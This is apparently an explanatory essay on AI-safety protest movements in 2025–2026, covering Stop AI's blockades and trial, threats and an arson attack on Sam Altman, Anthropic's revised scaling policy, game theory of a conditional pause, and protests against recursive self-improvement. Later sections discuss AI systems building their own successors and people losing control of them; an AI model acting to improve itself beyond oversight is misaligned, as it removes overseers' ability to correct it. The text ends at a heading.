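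Other researchers have studied the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's more extreme members raise or lower support for its moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Reading that a radical group used tactics such as property destruction or violence made participants more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

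Six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff seem to show the opposite. Participants gave less support to movements whose members blocked highways or vandalised property. Both results could be true, since a group that blocks a road might lose support itself and still make a milder group look better.

Some evidence of this comes from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive. The rise was small, and other news could have contributed to it.

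None of these studies was about AI, so applying them to PauseAI and Stop AI requires some guesswork. If the same effect applies, Stop AI's blockades could have helped PauseAI while making Stop AI less popular. But people can only prefer the moderate group if they can tell the two apart, and these two have similar names, overlapping histories and almost the same argument about extinction. PauseAI may therefore have had less to gain from a radical flank than Friends of the Earth did, and more to lose if something went badly wrong.

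### The quarrel over law-breaking

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had already decided against working with Kirchner and Reichstadter, who wanted to use civil disobedience (open, non-violent law-breaking in which protesters accept arrest). PauseAI explicitly rejects this tactic, and she told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Elmore wants "democratic change through democratic means", such as demonstrations on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. She also said that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that the public does not associate it with extreme views.

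People on the Effective Altruism Forum had the same argument after the open letter of March 2023. One writer proposed roadblocks, occupations of AI offices and sabotage of computing equipment, modeled on the British climate movement. The writer drew on Martin Luther King Jr.'s argument that direct action creates a tension that forces a community to confront an issue it has been avoiding.

A critic replied that this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Even if most people who consider blockading an AI company conclude that it would do harm, the few who are most optimistic can go ahead anyway, and the results affect everyone who cares about the issue. The critic worried that a blockade would turn engineers against safety work, polarise the issue, and lead the public to associate it with killer robots from films. The critic therefore thought that people in this position should consult widely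 before acting. The proposer asked whether the same applied to blockades of fossil fuel companies. The critic thought not, because experts broadly agree about carbon dioxide and climate protests were already so common that one more was unlikely to shape how people saw the whole cause.

This argument applies well to Stop AI. It was a small group in a new field, so each of its actions had an unusually large effect on how the public saw AI protesters. But the argument can also justify doing nothing for a very long time, particularly in a community already wary of campaigning.

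Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 that Stop AI saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, according to KQED. "Imagine if you believed that, as I do," she said, and asked what her listeners would do. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to take non-violent action against an imminent threat. He also thought the blockades had worked, because they had drawn worldwide attention and led to a subpoena for Altman.

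If everyone might be dead within three years, it is easier to justify trespassing, but also much worse things. It is hard to explain from the deadline alone why chaining a door is acceptable and violence is not. Stop AI's members needed a separate commitment to non-violence, which they said they had, and Wasow's results suggest it was good strategy as well as ethical. PauseAI has the same problem in principle, since its leaders also talk about extinction. But its rule against breaking the law is easier to enforce, because a volunteer who wants to go further has to leave long before anyone gets hurt.

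### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

The defendants in the OpenAI case did not deny blocking the company's doors. Reichstadter, Kirchner and Kaufmyn said they wanted a trial to publicise their cause. Stop AI said that a jury of ordinary people would have to consider the threat of extinction from AI for the first time.

In early November 2025 a member of their defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and handed Altman a subpoena while he was talking to the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Altman's lawyers tried to have it thrown out, and on 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge. Reichstadter told Levy (2025), a reporter for the local radio station KALW, that he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes" for his children's future. The court postponed the trial to 5 December and later to 29 January. On the evening of 4 December, the day before the trial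 had been due to start, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI for allegedly violating the order to stay away.

A judge quashed the subpoena that month. When the trial opened later in 2026, Kaufmyn was the only defendant, and she had learned the date just a few days before. About twenty supporters, most of them in red, joined her on the steps of City Hall. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a safety nonprofit called Evitable, told them that the companies had put a gun to everyone's head. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the press release. Reichstadter also spoke, close to tears. The reporter described him as still affiliated with Stop AI, although the group's account was that he had been removed.

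Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. In California, this defence requires a defendant to show, among other things, that they had no adequate legal alternative and reasonably believed their act was needed to prevent the harm. This would be difficult for Kaufmyn, who had turned down a police offer to use the public sidewalk and had helped block an office that was closed anyway.

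A California appeal court also rejected the necessity defence of an animal-rights activist charged with trespass, according to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. But the court ruled that the defendant should have been allowed to argue a mistake of law on two of the charges. The defendant had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that the plan was lawful, and a sincere belief that an act is legal can negate the specific intent that some offences require. One of the two charges was trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which Kaufmyn also faced. Activists who took similar legal advice beforehand might have a better chance on that charge, though it would not help with most others.

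The jury heard from Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who had signed the 2023 letter, and convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. The San Francisco District Attorney lists these as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. According to the Israeli news site ynet's report *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. This suggests they heard the argument in some form, but it is unclear whether the judge formally allowed them to acquit her on that basis. Brooke Jenkins, the District Attorney, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety. That seems to overstate the danger, since the protesters were sitting in front of an empty office.

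Kaufmyn had expected Russell's testimony to persuade at least some of the jurors, and said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Judge Michael Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business, which Mishaan attributed to First Amendment issues. He sentenced Kaufmyn on the remaining counts to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. She had faced up to a year and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. Begert also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order.

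She began her sentence on 14 August 2026, aged 69. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person believed to have been jailed for an anti-AI protest. "The first sentenced to jail" would be more accurate, since Reichstadter had been held without bond in December.

The jail term drew much more publicity than the trial. Journalists in Britain and Israel wrote about her, and the American news programme Democracy Now! broadcast her speaking from jail. But she used some of her airtime to say that the people building AI did not care about anyone else and expected to be "uploaded and made immortal". This was very different from what Samin had wanted, which was for the public to hear what scientists believe and why.

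Kaufmyn said Stop AI was already shifting its attention from company executives to City Hall, because politicians were "the ones that need to stop those companies". She was especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who had once come to her divorce party. City supervisors have little power over what companies train in data centres elsewhere, but lobbying them is legal and closer to what Elmore had wanted all along. The blockades continued, and in November 2026 police arrested protesters at Anthropic.

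There is no known verdict in Reichstadter's case. Kirchner has never stood trial.

### Kirchner's disappearance

In November 2025, Kirchner, 27, allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during an argument about how to run the group, in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. The group expelled him, and he posted online that he was no longer associated with it.

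On 21 November he failed to appear at the hearing where Reichstadter spoke to reporters, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. That day callers told the police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco to "murder people". OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Some of the warnings came from Stop AI. The group wrote publicly the next day that his behaviour had made its members fear he might get a weapon and use it against employees of companies trying to build superintelligence, but that they still cared about him.

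No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch. "We're worried about you and we really care about you," she said.

It would be unfair to conclude from this that civil disobedience leads to violence. Kirchner was one man, apparently in distress, and millions of people have blocked doors and roads without threatening anyone. The other members behaved well, reporting a founder of their own group to the police and to the company they were campaigning against. But Stop AI was tiny, and Kirchner had done as much as anyone to set its direction. His case was the obvious example for anyone who had worried that the group's language of emergency would push someone to abandon non-violence.

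### The attack on Sam Altman

On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

Goldman reported weak links between Moreno-Gama and both PauseAI and Stop AI. Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of his messages explicitly called for violence. He had also introduced himself on Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said that someone answered with a firm yes and that Moreno-Gama then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

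Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore added that the Discord server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that the man had never held any official role. These are the groups' own accounts, but they are specific, and Goldman reported nothing that contradicts them. There is no evidence that anyone in either group knew of a plan or encouraged one.

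Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety campaigners, blamed the groups' message. She argued that when prominent figures keep insisting that extinction is imminent, young and anxious followers can become radicalised without anyone calling for violence. Her argument does not depend on the suspect having been a member. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, disagreed about where the blame lay. He distinguished people who want to regulate or pause a technology from those who want to destroy it by force. He warned that ignoring the first group's concerns can cause resentment and, at the margins, lead to violence.

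Weiss-Blatt is probably right that frightening predictions will occasionally affect a frightened person very badly. But that does not make the predictions false, and people who sincerely think a technology might kill everyone can hardly be expected to keep quiet. They do have a duty not to exaggerate. When Stop AI put the chance of extinction above 99% in a 2024 press release, it gave impressionable readers much more reason for despair than the evidence supports.

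The attack hurt PauseAI as Elmore was finishing preparations for a demonstration on Capitol Hill. When she landed in Washington, reporters were asking her about the firebombing. She said people had "really smeared" the group by connecting it to the attack, but she expected the public to learn to tell the groups apart as it came to understand AI better.

Some members of Stop AI became anxious about being linked to the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five leaders, told Goldman that the attack made non-violent organising more important, because it could "give people something other than violence to do". She said the group would keep protesting at the headquarters of the leading AI companies in San Francisco. It had joined a much larger march there the month before.

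## The marches of March and July 2026 and the demand for a conditional pause

The march that Stop AI joined started outside Anthropic on 21 March 2026, and a second followed on 11 July. Michaël Trazzi, who had fasted outside Google DeepMind the previous September, organised both through his group, Stop the AI Race. He was still asking for a conditional pause, as he had of DeepMind, in which each company promises to stop if the others do. On 24 February, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause, which gave him a new reason to ask. But it was also quarrelling with the Pentagon at the time, which made it more popular with some of the people protesting against AI.

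### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Until then, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from that May, Anthropic wrote that if a model still in training needed better protection against theft than the company could yet provide, "we will pause training until we have implemented" the necessary standard.

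Anthropic's promise had an exception, set out in a footnote. If another developer was about to build something equally dangerous without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, that the original 2023 policy already allowed this, but only in an extreme emergency, and that Anthropic widened the exception in the second version.

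Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter safeguards are now only recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes this to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

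Anthropic retained some narrow promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the work of large teams of top researchers. If it is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay such a model if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

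Anthropic's promise to wait if it has a clear lead comes close to what Trazzi wanted, because the company would have that lead if every rival verifiably stopped. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had a lead, and it would have to wait only until it was satisfied with its own safety argument.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day, saying that its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model was dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Holden Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite, gave a franker account of his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way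 to have the required security by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down nearly as much. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that none had.

This is a good argument against the old rule, since a company that would lose a lot of money by finding danger will be tempted not to find it. But it also supports having someone else check for danger. Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish regular reports on how risky its models are, but it mostly writes them itself and needs outside reviewers only in certain cases.

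Others criticized the change. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called it "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund also disliked it at first. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that a published report admitting to high risk would cause less alarm. They later changed their minds, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

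Stop the AI Race (2026) told its supporters that Anthropic had "quietly dropped" the commitment. That is only half fair, because Anthropic announced and defended the new policy in public, and Karnofsky described the move away from implied promises to pause as its biggest change. But the company's announcement never uses the word "pause", so a casual reader could easily have missed this change. Anthropic kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

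### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to prohibit the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The two sides could not agree on the wording, and OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the military's main AI supplier. On 5 March the Pentagon said it had formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave military contractors six months to stop using the company's AI.

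Two days earlier, about three dozen people had protested at OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Many were there with QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to give up ChatGPT. Most of those the reporter talked to used AI regularly, and several were loyal Claude users who had never needed to quit ChatGPT. River Bellamy, a software engineer, was angriest about the government's attempt to crush Anthropic, and he thought OpenAI had been complicit in it. "People have the right to say no to a contract," he said.

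This sympathy had little to do with the risk of extinction, and some of it may have rested on a misunderstanding. Platformer pointed out that Amodei had said he objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate them, and that Anthropic had recently taken part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms. Claude had also helped to analyse data for American strikes on Iran. But most companies do not turn down a powerful customer at considerable cost, as Anthropic had done.

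David Krueger, the AI researcher who later spoke at Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, was also outside OpenAI that day, telling the other protesters that AI would kill everybody. He told Platformer that he wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition". The reporter wasn't sure there was one, since the protesters shared little besides a dislike of OpenAI. Anyone who wanted these people to protest at Anthropic needed a demand that someone who liked Claude could support. A conditional pause met that need, because a marcher could think Anthropic was the best of the companies and still want all of them to stop.

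### From Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, 21 March

The march began at noon on a Saturday with a rally at 500 Howard Street, where Guido Reichstadter had fasted. After speeches, the marchers were to walk to OpenAI in Mission Bay and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the Mission District, with more speeches at each. The day was to end with a party in Dolores Park.

The speakers included Krueger, Berkeley professor Will Fithian, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest groups to warn about superintelligence. People from PauseAI, QuitGPT and a group called Humans First were also due to take part. Futurism reported that Reichstadter attended.

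Estimates of the turnout differ widely. Two days beforehand, Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, for the local television station KGO, described "dozens" outside Anthropic, while Futurism reported nearly 200. The event page shows that 189 people "went", but this is a count of registrations. Some registrants presumably stayed at home, and other people may have come without registering or used a separate page for anonymous sign-ups. A crowd of 100 to 200 would fit most of this evidence, and could still be described as "dozens".

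Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, which was probably true, though previous ones had been very small. A march in London on 28 February had already been larger. More than 300 people walked past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask the companies' chief executives to support a pause publicly, according to PauseAI (2026). Platformer reported that organisers had put the crowd at up to 500.

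### From OpenAI to Anthropic and Google, 11 July

In May, Stop the AI Race announced a second march for 27 June and promised to go "bigger this time". It told people to bring their families and dogs, which may have been partly meant to make the march look harmless a month after the attack on Sam Altman's home. The organisers later moved the date to 11 July. They reversed the order of the stops, starting at OpenAI and going through downtown to Anthropic, and replaced xAI with Google, whose DeepMind division had been Trazzi's first target.

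Trazzi announced that 13 groups would take part and expected some of the March speakers to return, including Soares, Krueger and Fithian. He also quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who had joked that about half the participants were "from our conspiracy" and half from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. Alexander thought such a march had to work this way.

In *You Should Come to The AI Protest* (2026), Ronak Mehta tried to persuade employees of the AI companies to join the march. He told them that it was legal and would have a police escort, and that they would not really be protesting against their employers, who had "gestured at this in principle" without committing to it. He also thought they would be unusually convincing because, unlike a nurse or an artist, they could say that they were building these systems and still wanted to slow down. Reichstadter had also appealed to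 Anthropic's staff, but he asked them to help shut down their company's main work, while Mehta asked only for a Saturday afternoon.

The novelist Robin Sloan, who marched, estimated the crowd in the "low hundreds". *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes good weather, a marching band and a polite, goofy mood. A commenter on Mehta's post cited a survey of 25 marchers, about 12.5% of the total, which implies a crowd of about 200, but did not make clear which of the two marches was surveyed. Trazzi had also expected about 200. The July march may have been a little bigger than the March one, but there is no good evidence that it was much bigger.

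Sloan wrote that he would have stayed away from a march with the message "AI BAD", but he came because the organisers had an objective that the companies could conceivably meet. Reichstadter's supporters could not easily have said the same about his main demand.

### How the demand differed from Reichstadter's

Reichstadter had wanted Anthropic to stop unconditionally, and told Futurism during his fast that none of the companies had a right to endanger his life and his family's. If he was right, Anthropic could not justify continuing on the grounds that OpenAI would carry on, just as a factory cannot justify poisoning a river on the grounds that the factory upstream does it too.

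Stop the AI Race accepted that the companies were under competitive pressure, and asked each to stop only "if every other lab in the world credibly does the same". "Slowing down requires coordination, not unilateral action," the group wrote in an early announcement of the March march. Anthropic had given almost exactly this reason for dropping its promise, so it could not easily dismiss the demand as naive. The group argued that because Amodei had said he would like more time but could not slow down alone, he should say publicly what he would do if others slowed down too.

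The early announcement also claimed that "public pressure works", citing Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had spoken favourably of a pause in January 2026, four months after the fasts in London. There is no evidence that the fasts influenced his remarks. Trazzi was right, though, that when chief executives say what they would expect to do, they are not committing to do it.

The meaning of "does the same" matters a great deal. If each company promises to stop only after the others have stopped, they can all keep their promises forever while nobody stops. A commenter on Mehta's post preferred a reading that avoids this, in which each company promises to stop once every major company has made the same promise. All the promises would then take effect when the last company made its own, and nobody would have to stop first. This version is clearly better, but neither the March announcements nor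 Sloan's wording of the demand states it explicitly.

### What a promise can and can't do

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. An example shows when the comparison holds, using made-up numbers to score the outcomes for a lab that cares about both safety and success.

| | The others pause | The others race |
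|---|---|---|
| The lab pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The lab races | 2 or 4 | 1 |

The lab prefers everyone pausing (3) to everyone racing (1), and its worst outcome is pausing alone (0). Its payoff from racing while everyone else pauses is uncertain.

Suppose racing while the others pause is worth 2 to the lab. The lab might think so if it believed that superintelligence would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, leaving little to win. If the others pause, it does better by pausing too, since 3 is more than 2. Its only reason not to pause is fear that the others will race. If it thinks they will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so pausing is better when *p* is more than one half. A conditional promise removes most of this fear, because the lab stops only when the others do and so doesn't end up with 0. This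 works without punishment, as long as the lab can see that the others have stopped.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 4, because the lab thinks it could build superintelligence safely and would gain a lot by getting there first. Racing is then better for the lab whatever the others do, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Every lab would promise to pause, then break the promise once the others had stopped. To prevent this, the average penalty for cheating, counting the times a cheat isn't caught, has to exceed the 1 point gained. The penalty must therefore be more than 2 if inspectors would catch a cheat half the time, and more than 10 if they would catch only one in ten.

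The marchers' demand has a built-in penalty. If a company is caught cheating, the condition for the pause no longer holds and the others are free to start again. If that returns the cheat to an ordinary race, it gets 1 instead of 4, and a chance of detection above one in three is enough to deter it. But this assumes that the others catch up at once. If the cheat has gained a head start and still gets 2.5 after being caught, the chance of detection has to be above two in three. If it still gets 3 or more, even perfect inspections can't deter it on their own, and someone has to impose a further punishment.

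So "credibly" has to mean that outsiders can detect a breach early and that a lab would lose more than it gained by cheating. Stop the AI Race's early announcement specified "independent auditors ensuring compliance". The shorter version it left on the page after the March event asks companies to pause "if every other lab does the same", but omits the most important part of the demand, that the pause be credible and independently audited.

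The example also shows why the activists talk so much about extinction. If they can convince a chief executive that nobody wins the race, racing alone is worth 2 to that company instead of 4, and the company needs much less policing. But they would have to convince every chief executive. Karnofsky rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry because he thought some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Some of them may even prefer a general race to a general pause. Such a company has no reason to make the promise sincerely, so the others' promises would never take effect, and only a government could make it stop.

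Krueger's plan allows for this. He wanted company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. Trazzi told KGO that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI", but he didn't say how. The promises might help by making it harder for politicians to argue that the industry would never accept a pause. They could also mean little, because a chief executive who is sure that China will never stop can promise to pause if everyone else does without expecting to have to do so.

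### China and verification

The usual objection to a pause is that China would race ahead while America paused. Scott Alexander mocked people who make this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one side keeps proposing a mutual agreement and the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. He argued that almost nobody is asking for a unilateral pause, and he was right about the main activists. PauseAI's treaty would include China, and by July Trazzi was naming China in his demand. But Reichstadter had demanded that Anthropic act unilaterally.

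Naming China answers the objection but makes the promise less likely to take effect. In March, the activists wanted companies to promise to stop if every other major lab did. That already included Chinese labs, but a reader who thought mostly of OpenAI, Google and xAI could imagine a few chief executives settling it among themselves. In July, the activists named China, which made it clear that Beijing would have to agree.

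It is harder to say whether China would agree. PauseAI argues that China already regulates AI more strictly than almost any other country and was the only one to mention a pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI. This is weak evidence. Much of China's regulation aims to control what people can read, and a government can censor chatbots and still want the strongest AI in the world. Alexander argues that China has more reason to pause than America because it is losing the race. That seems plausible, but a pause would also keep China in second place, so it might want something in return.

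Even if China signed an agreement to pause, it might cheat. One reader of Astral Codex Ten worried that America could catch China quickly and still lose some or all of its lead, because China had spent the pause building chip factories. China would keep most of what it had gained, and building factories would not even break a promise to stop developing frontier models. An agreement that covered only training would let everyone prepare for the day it ended. PauseAI's proposal to restrict computing hardware as well would deal with this.

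Several people, including experts cited by Fortune (2026), have compared such a treaty to nuclear arms control. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* accepts the comparison as a guide to designing the rules but not to enforcing them. Inspectors can't tell what a model is for by looking at it, as they can with a centrifuge. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making fairly advanced chips within a year after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

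The activists answer that inspectors would need to look only at chips and data centres, not at models. Alexander thinks America and China could monitor each other's chips and data centres with less intrusion than nuclear inspections involve. Companies could keep running their existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use but would not have to shut anything down. This answer is reasonable for the next few years, while a frontier model still needs a huge data centre, but it gets weaker as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

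Aaron Scher, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, argues for stopping soon because nobody knows how close to superintelligence it is safe to go. A low limit on AI capabilities would also give inspectors more time to notice cheating, because a cheat starting from further back needs longer to reach anything dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on this, restricting enrichment so that Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb.

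None of these inspections existed in 2026, and some people inside the companies thought they were the main thing missing. In late July, employees of the leading labs called in an open letter for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, Fortune reported. That would provide much of what the labs needed to meet Trazzi's condition. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios.

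By September Trazzi was no longer relying on the chief executives. Amodei and Altman had just called for the government to intervene, and Washington had not responded, so he announced a march for 17 September from OpenAI to Anthropic and then City Hall. He wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in San Francisco. This was a very different demand, because a pause in one city would be neither conditional nor global. Even if the city could enforce it, the pause would stop OpenAI and Anthropic while Google's researchers in London and competitors in China continued, which is the outcome that scores 0.

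## The blockade and the second hunger strike, November and December 2026

On Thursday 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters at 500 Howard Street. Dozens of them blocked the entrance, and police arrested four, including Guido Reichstadter. The following Monday, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike there. Both protests were mainly about recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Activists had feared RSI for years, but in 2026 Anthropic began to publish evidence that it was getting closer.

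### Why the protests turned to self-improving AI

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who heads its research institute, predicted in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 someone would more likely than not be able to tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and have it do so without human help (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

On 4 June Clark and Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about how far AI was already being used to build AI at Anthropic. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, Fortune (2026) reported, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code each quarter as before 2025. Clark and Favaro wrote that the company had not reached recursive self-improvement and that it was not inevitable, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

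The code figures are less alarming than they sound because they measure output, not progress. Eight times as much code does not make AI improve eight times as fast if much of the code is routine or researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, but that people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth running. An AI would have to do both to improve itself without help. Still, Anthropic acknowledged that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for people to lose control, which is what the activists fear most.

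When Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in September 2025, he could only guess what its engineers were working on, but a year later protesters could quote the company's own figures. Michaël Trazzi had named self-improving AI as his reason for the protest in March, but he asked for a pause in frontier development generally. By November, many protesters were asking specifically for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

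### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), he had spent three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He started at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he wanted a more cautious employer. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts all three years at Anthropic, which seems to be a mistake.

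Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Many people suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. Coxon had worked with the people concerned and no longer had a product to promote, so his account is good evidence that they held this belief, though weaker evidence that they were right.

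Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that the missing plan was for controlling superintelligent AI, and that Anthropic had removed from its "charter" a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. That pledge was actually in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic had dropped it in February.

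Fortune carried an Associated Press report that 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts. The figure is probably a count of views, including repeat views by the same person. Even so, he must have reached many more people in a few days than the fasts and marches had in a year.

People worried about AI risk often advised one another to work at the most careful company, and Coxon had done so. His departure therefore carried more weight with them than another Stop AI protest would have. Reichstadter had said during his fast that he hoped to find ten people of integrity at Anthropic. In November, after leaving the company, Coxon stood outside with the protesters.

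### What Anthropic told investors

Coxon resigned while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. To do this, the company had to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission describing its business and the risks to investors. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, a report for the local news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) quoted Anthropic's warning in the prospectus that, unless developers put good guardrails in place, advanced AI might act independently and "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

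Pho described this danger as part of the selling point, which is probably too strong. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. The words about guardrails also matter, because Anthropic justifies building such systems by arguing that it is more likely than its rivals to provide guardrails. But the prospectus is a more formal admission than the interviews and jokes activists had been quoting for years, because Anthropic is legally responsible for what it told investors and its lawyers presumably read every word.

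Anthropic also told investors that its technology had passed a "threshold" that called for precautions against RSI, according to the Gizmodo article *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). This disclosure is more specific than the general warning, and more informative about Claude's part in building Claude, because it concerns systems that Anthropic already has.

The threshold is presumably one of those in the Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, the disclosure shows what changed when the policy was rewritten in February. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had feared that such an admission could force a long pause under the old policy. Under the new one, Anthropic could make the admission in a share prospectus and go ahead with the sale. Karnofsky could say that the new policy worked as intended, because the company no longer had a strong reason to hide bad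 news. An activist could say that a threshold is not much use if work continues after it is crossed. Both are right, and whether it is safe to carry on depends on how good the precautions are.

Pho dates the filing to October and Davis to November. Companies usually amend a prospectus several times before the shares go on sale, so the two reporters may have meant different versions.

The listing gave the protesters a day when reporters would already be writing about Anthropic. It also gave them a new reason to worry, because Anthropic's directors would then have to explain a pause to far more shareholders, many of whom had bought shares expecting fast growth. On 18 November, the day before trading began, critics published the MisAnthropic Statement, which says that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. The main complaint that day was about recursive self-improvement, judging by the Future of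 Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

### The New York lobby, 9 November

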